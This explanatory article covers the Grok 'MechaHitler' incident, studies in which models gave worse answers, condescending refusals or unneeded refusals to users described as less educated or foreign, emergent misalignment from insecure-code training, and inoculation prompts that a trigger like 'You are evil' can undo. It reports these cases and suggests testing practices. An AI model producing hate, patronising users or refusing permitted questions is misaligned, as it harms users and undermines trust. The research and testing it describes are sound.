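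By then Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok also claimed that a woman in a video screenshot had celebrated the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas, and offered the surname "Steinberg" as an explanation for this. NPR found what appears to be the same video online from four years before the floods. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Hitler. Members of Congress wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

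xAI ran ablations to find the cause, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It blamed three of the added lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

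The company deleted the instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the problem to confirm it was gone. It also added monitoring and new checks before releases.

### Matching the tone of a hateful post

A base model given a hateful thread tends to continue it with more hate, because such threads usually continue that way. Post-training teaches an assistant to disagree or decline instead. An instruction to match the tone of the post works against this training.

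The instruction to reply like a human adds to the problem, because the people who reply to a hateful post are not typical X users. Suppose 2% of the people who write replies are extremists, and each is 50 times as likely as anyone else to reply to a hateful post. Extremists then write about half of the replies to it. A model that imitates those replies will sound like an extremist about half the time, compared with 2% of the time elsewhere.

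Grok's own replies also stay in the thread and become further evidence of what kind of conversation it is. CBS News reports that Grok admitted its apparent mistake about the woman's identity several times but kept making antisemitic comments about "Steinberg", sometimes in the same conversation.

The line about tone specifies the task as imitating the surrounding text, so whoever writes the post strongly influences the quality of the answer. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in coding agents, which were more likely to repeat a project's security flaws when instructed to follow its style.

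Matching a tone can also change the content of an answer, because the two go together in the text a model was trained on. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes a test soon after the incident, in which CNN's Hadas Gold asked Grok 4, a newer version, to adopt a white nationalist tone. It produced conspiracy theories about Jews as well as the style. CNN got such answers several times over several days, but by that Sunday the same prompt no longer produced them. The prompt named an ideology, so it was a stronger push than an instruction to match the tone of a post.

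### What outsiders could not check

xAI's explanation is plausible, but the statement gives no results from the ablations. It does not say how often Grok's replies were hateful with all the added lines, or how far this fell when xAI removed each one. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment, which would have required the same model, the same code and the same threads. Many of Grok's posts also disappeared afterwards.

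Another prompt change makes the cause harder to identify. A few days earlier, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI had been publishing this prompt since an earlier incident in May. NPR attributed Grok's behaviour to the new instruction and reported that xAI removed it on 8 July. The published instruction and the outdated ones may have been active during the same hours and could have reinforced each other. Ablations could separate their effects, but xAI didn't mention the published instruction in its statement.

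Musk, who owned xAI, gave explanations that only partly matched the company's. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Maginative quotes a 12 July post in which Musk, after spending hours on the system prompt, complained of "too much garbage" in the foundation model underlying the chatbot. xAI said in its statement that the cause was independent of the underlying model. That may be true of what changed on 7 July, but a prompt can only bring out text the model can write. A model trained on other data might have followed the same instructions with less harm.

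The incident also doesn't show how often Grok failed, because nobody outside xAI knows how many ordinary replies it wrote in those 16 hours. The worst replies spread furthest, and some users were deliberately provoking Grok, although Engadget notes that some Nazi references came without any prompting.

Outsiders can learn more about a change by asking a model the same questions before and after it, as The New York Times did with Grok, according to The Decoder. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt changes did not affect all subjects equally.

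In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, even ones about baseball statistics. Informed Comment (2025) reports that researchers also got similar replies by putting an instruction to treat the claim as true before their prompts. This shows that a short instruction can cause such behaviour, though not that xAI's prompt contained the same words.

Text from a web search can have side effects too. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4 sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about its own earlier behaviour. Neither the user nor xAI had meant to put that text in its context.

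### Answers that change with the described user

Users also supply context that they don't intend as an instruction. Their spelling and vocabulary are clues to their education, and many products store facts about them. ChatGPT, for example, saves details that users ask it to remember and others that it selects itself, then uses them in later conversations (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026).

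In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether such details change the accuracy of answers. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one experiment, the biographies came in pairs that differed in education but had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

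| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
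| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Only Claude clearly gave worse answers to less educated users, with by far the largest loss for the Iranian one. GPT-4's differences were not significant. Llama 3's science score fell sharply with every biography, but the losses did not follow education, since the more educated American got worse answers than the less educated one. Irrelevant details may have caused some of these losses, as names and favourite colours did in the tests of expert roles.

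Other biographies had a wider effect. In one, Alexei, from a small Russian village, wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars. With biographies like this, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies, mostly written by a language model, were caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. When they adapted real biographies of PhD students, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no significant differences between countries, and Llama 3's science scores were slightly higher than with no biography. Claude did worse for the Iranian students, but it did better on TruthfulQA for the Chinese students than it did with no biography.

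Some of Claude's losses came from refusals, which the researchers did not count as right answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.8% for educated foreigners, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.6% without a biography. The biographies did not raise the refusal rates of GPT-4 or Llama 3. Claude once declined to tell a less educated Russian which bombs release much of their energy as heat, but answered correctly (nuclear) when there was no biography.

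The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude sometimes wrote as a character from the user's world instead of as an assistant. One answer began with a stage direction about speaking in broken English, then described what people worry about "in my village". Claude did this without an instruction to match the user's tone like the one added to Grok's prompt.

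Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways post-training might cause the lower accuracy. Human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, which would teach a model to give such people worse answers. Training may also discourage a model from answering when the answer might mislead someone. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed outside the user's life experience and that it didn't want to guess. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right.

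### Newer models and more natural clues

Studies from 2026 vary other traits of the user, and their results differ on how much these traits matter. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports large drops in score from the wording of the question. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on MMLU in standard English and between 68.8% and 73.7% in versions with the English of second-language speakers, depending on their first language. DeepSeek-3.2 fell from 83.6% to between 65.9% and 69.6%. Typos alone lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by at most 4.9 points.

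A loss of 12 to 17 points is surprisingly large for such a strong model. Rewriting an exam question can also blur its meaning, and then even an unbiased expert would get more answers wrong. Giving human experts the same rewritten questions would show how much of the loss comes from blurred meaning.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested writing tasks instead, with 34 open models and about 191,000 variants of real users' prompts. The models didn't copy misspellings, but their answers did mirror the prompt's vocabulary and rhetoric. Answer quality also differed substantially between the most and least fluent prompts. This suggests that post-training has taught models to ignore surface errors, but that the wider style of the context still affects the style of the output. This is a problem for users who want help writing better English, because the answer can mirror the style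 they are trying to improve.

Differences between groups were much smaller in real conversations. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added a new question to the end of each of tens of thousands of conversations between people and language models. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B then answered with salary recommendations or with yes or no on medical, legal, political and benefits matters. Even between the groups that differed most, at most two answers in 50 changed. Education and English proficiency were among the traits that mattered least.

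Individual conversations could shift a recommended salary by up to $20,000, whereas the largest significant gap between groups was $883. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did. Someone who has been discussing a job search may get a different figure from someone who has been planning a trip, even if their backgrounds are the same.

These results don't directly contradict Poole-Dayan and colleagues' findings. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured differences in advice, not accuracy, and the final question had the same wording for everyone. A real conversation also reveals less about a user than a biography does. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to infer users' traits from their conversations, gender and English proficiency were the only traits on which it did better than always naming the most common group.

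A name can be a strong clue if the model recognizes it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 users. Seventy were well-known AI researchers, and the rest were other celebrities, ordinary people, and invented people listed as working for the researchers' employers. When the user was one of the AI researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points. Claude was also 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, but 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious when they came from Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI.

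In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. The effect did not consistently grow or shrink in newer versions, but in most families newer models mentioned the user less often in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases and the latest GPT and Claude models in under 3%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63%. The average shifts were small, and none of these tasks measured the accuracy of factual answers. The results do show that a test with invented names can miss behaviour that depends on a real name.

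### Why a cue changes more than the trait it names

Nothing in Alexei's biography indicated whether he should hear how nuclear bombs work. One explanation for such side effects is that traits are correlated. People who write differently also tend to differ in what they know, what they want and whom they talk to. A cue that makes one trait more likely therefore changes the model's predictions about the others.

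In the clearest example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained post-trained models on answers that contained insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the result: the models behaved in toxic and harmful ways on prompts unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear when the training code was secure or when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose.

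Marks and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, by asking what sort of character would give the answer the model was trained to give. Someone who plants vulnerabilities in a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. In a similar experiment, models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds later gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late 19th century.

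Such evidence can build up fast. Suppose a model initially assigns a 98% chance that the assistant is competent and honest, 1% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious, and that these three kinds of assistant write vulnerable code unasked in 1%, 30% and 60% of cases respectively. One example of vulnerable code raises the chance of a malicious assistant from 1% to 32%, and a second raises it to 78%. But if the user asked for vulnerable code and all three would comply equally often, the examples are no evidence about character, and the chance stays at 1%.

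This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which developers add a prompt during training that requests or explains the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on insecure code no longer became broadly misaligned when the training prompts asked for such code.

The calculation treats training as exact reasoning from evidence, which it isn't. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow training as eroding a model's earlier safety training. Both explanations could be true, since weakening the Assistant character would make other characters more likely to appear. But erosion alone doesn't easily explain why an educational purpose prevents the effect when the code is just as insecure.

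Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The models behaved well with no system prompt, or with one that called them helpful, honest and harmless. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect. A company could therefore test such a model with an ordinary prompt, find nothing wrong, and then bring out the behaviour by deploying it as a coding assistant.

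Insecure code in the context usually has a narrower effect than insecure code in the training data. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, neighbouring code made little difference when its weaknesses could not arise in the new program. One likely reason is that post-training has already given the model much more evidence about the Assistant than a few files in a folder can outweigh. Further training changes the model's weights and usually involves many more examples.

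### Drifting away from the Assistant

Long conversations can supply more evidence than a single prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's position along the axis mentioned earlier, which separates the Assistant from other characters, is "somewhat fragile". People can deliberately push the model away from the Assistant with certain prompts, but it can also drift away in certain kinds of natural conversation.

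The mechanism is probably the one described for Grok's threads. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so a small departure from the usual character makes a larger one more likely. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research that fits this explanation, where models became more likely to refuse or flatter once they had already done so in the conversation. They also cite a finding that models do worse at coding, mathematics and summaries when the information they need arrives over several messages instead of one. That decline may have nothing to do with character, since a model that answers too early can get stuck with a wrong assumption. A user who notices either problem can start a new conversation and put everything the model needs in the first message.

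### Testing prompts in deployed products

xAI says that it normally tests a new model alone, then tests it again inside the Grok product with its system prompt and the kinds of people who use X. The outdated instructions came in through a different part of the software, and the statement doesn't say whether that update went through the same tests. The members of Congress asked xAI whether it had followed its normal process, and whether anyone had seen signs of antisemitism before the release.

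A developer can guard against this by testing the final text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds. A program can compare this text with the last tested version and hold back an update if the instructions differ. The developer should also repeat the tests when the model changes, even if the prompt doesn't, because Sclar and colleagues found that prompt layouts that work well for one model often don't work well for another.

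The test messages should include the worst text that the product is likely to receive. This means hateful threads, like those xAI simulated afterwards, for a chatbot that replies in public, and pages with false or hostile claims, including claims about the chatbot itself, for one that searches the web. Some test conversations should be long, because a test that stops after one reply will miss drift. If a test fails, removing one instruction at a time can identify the cause, but developers should also try removing instructions in pairs, because some may cause harm only in combination.

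Developers can test for unequal treatment by asking the same questions as different users. The tests should include a neutral biography of similar length, because some biographies lowered Llama 3's science score regardless of the user's education. They should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because the two need different fixes. They should also vary how the user writes, and include some real, recognizable names if the product passes names to the model. Developers need to compare answers rather than just read the model's reasoning, because the latest GPT and Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the user in their reasoning.

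A small test would be enough to detect a loss as large as Claude's 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but detecting a difference of a few points can take hundreds or even thousands of questions, as it does when comparing two prompts.

Tests before release can't cover every answer, so users still need to check important facts in another source. Checking matters most when the model answers in an expert's voice. Xiao and colleagues found that expert roles made answers deeper but no more accurate, so a reader who takes depth as a sign of accuracy will trust these answers too much.

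Whether readers do this is less certain. The closest evidence is from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models correct false statements. English, German and Chinese speakers rated a statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading a model's response to it. Most of the ways models pushed back against a false statement did not make clear to readers that it was false. The responses could be indirect or mix the correction with agreement. So the style of an answer can leave readers with a false belief even when the answer contains the correction.

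That experiment did not vary how expert the responses sounded. A direct test would show readers true and false claims, each in both plain and specialist wording, and ask how much they trust each one. If specialist wording raised trust in the false claims as much as in the true ones, expert roles would make a model's mistakes harder to notice without making them less common.
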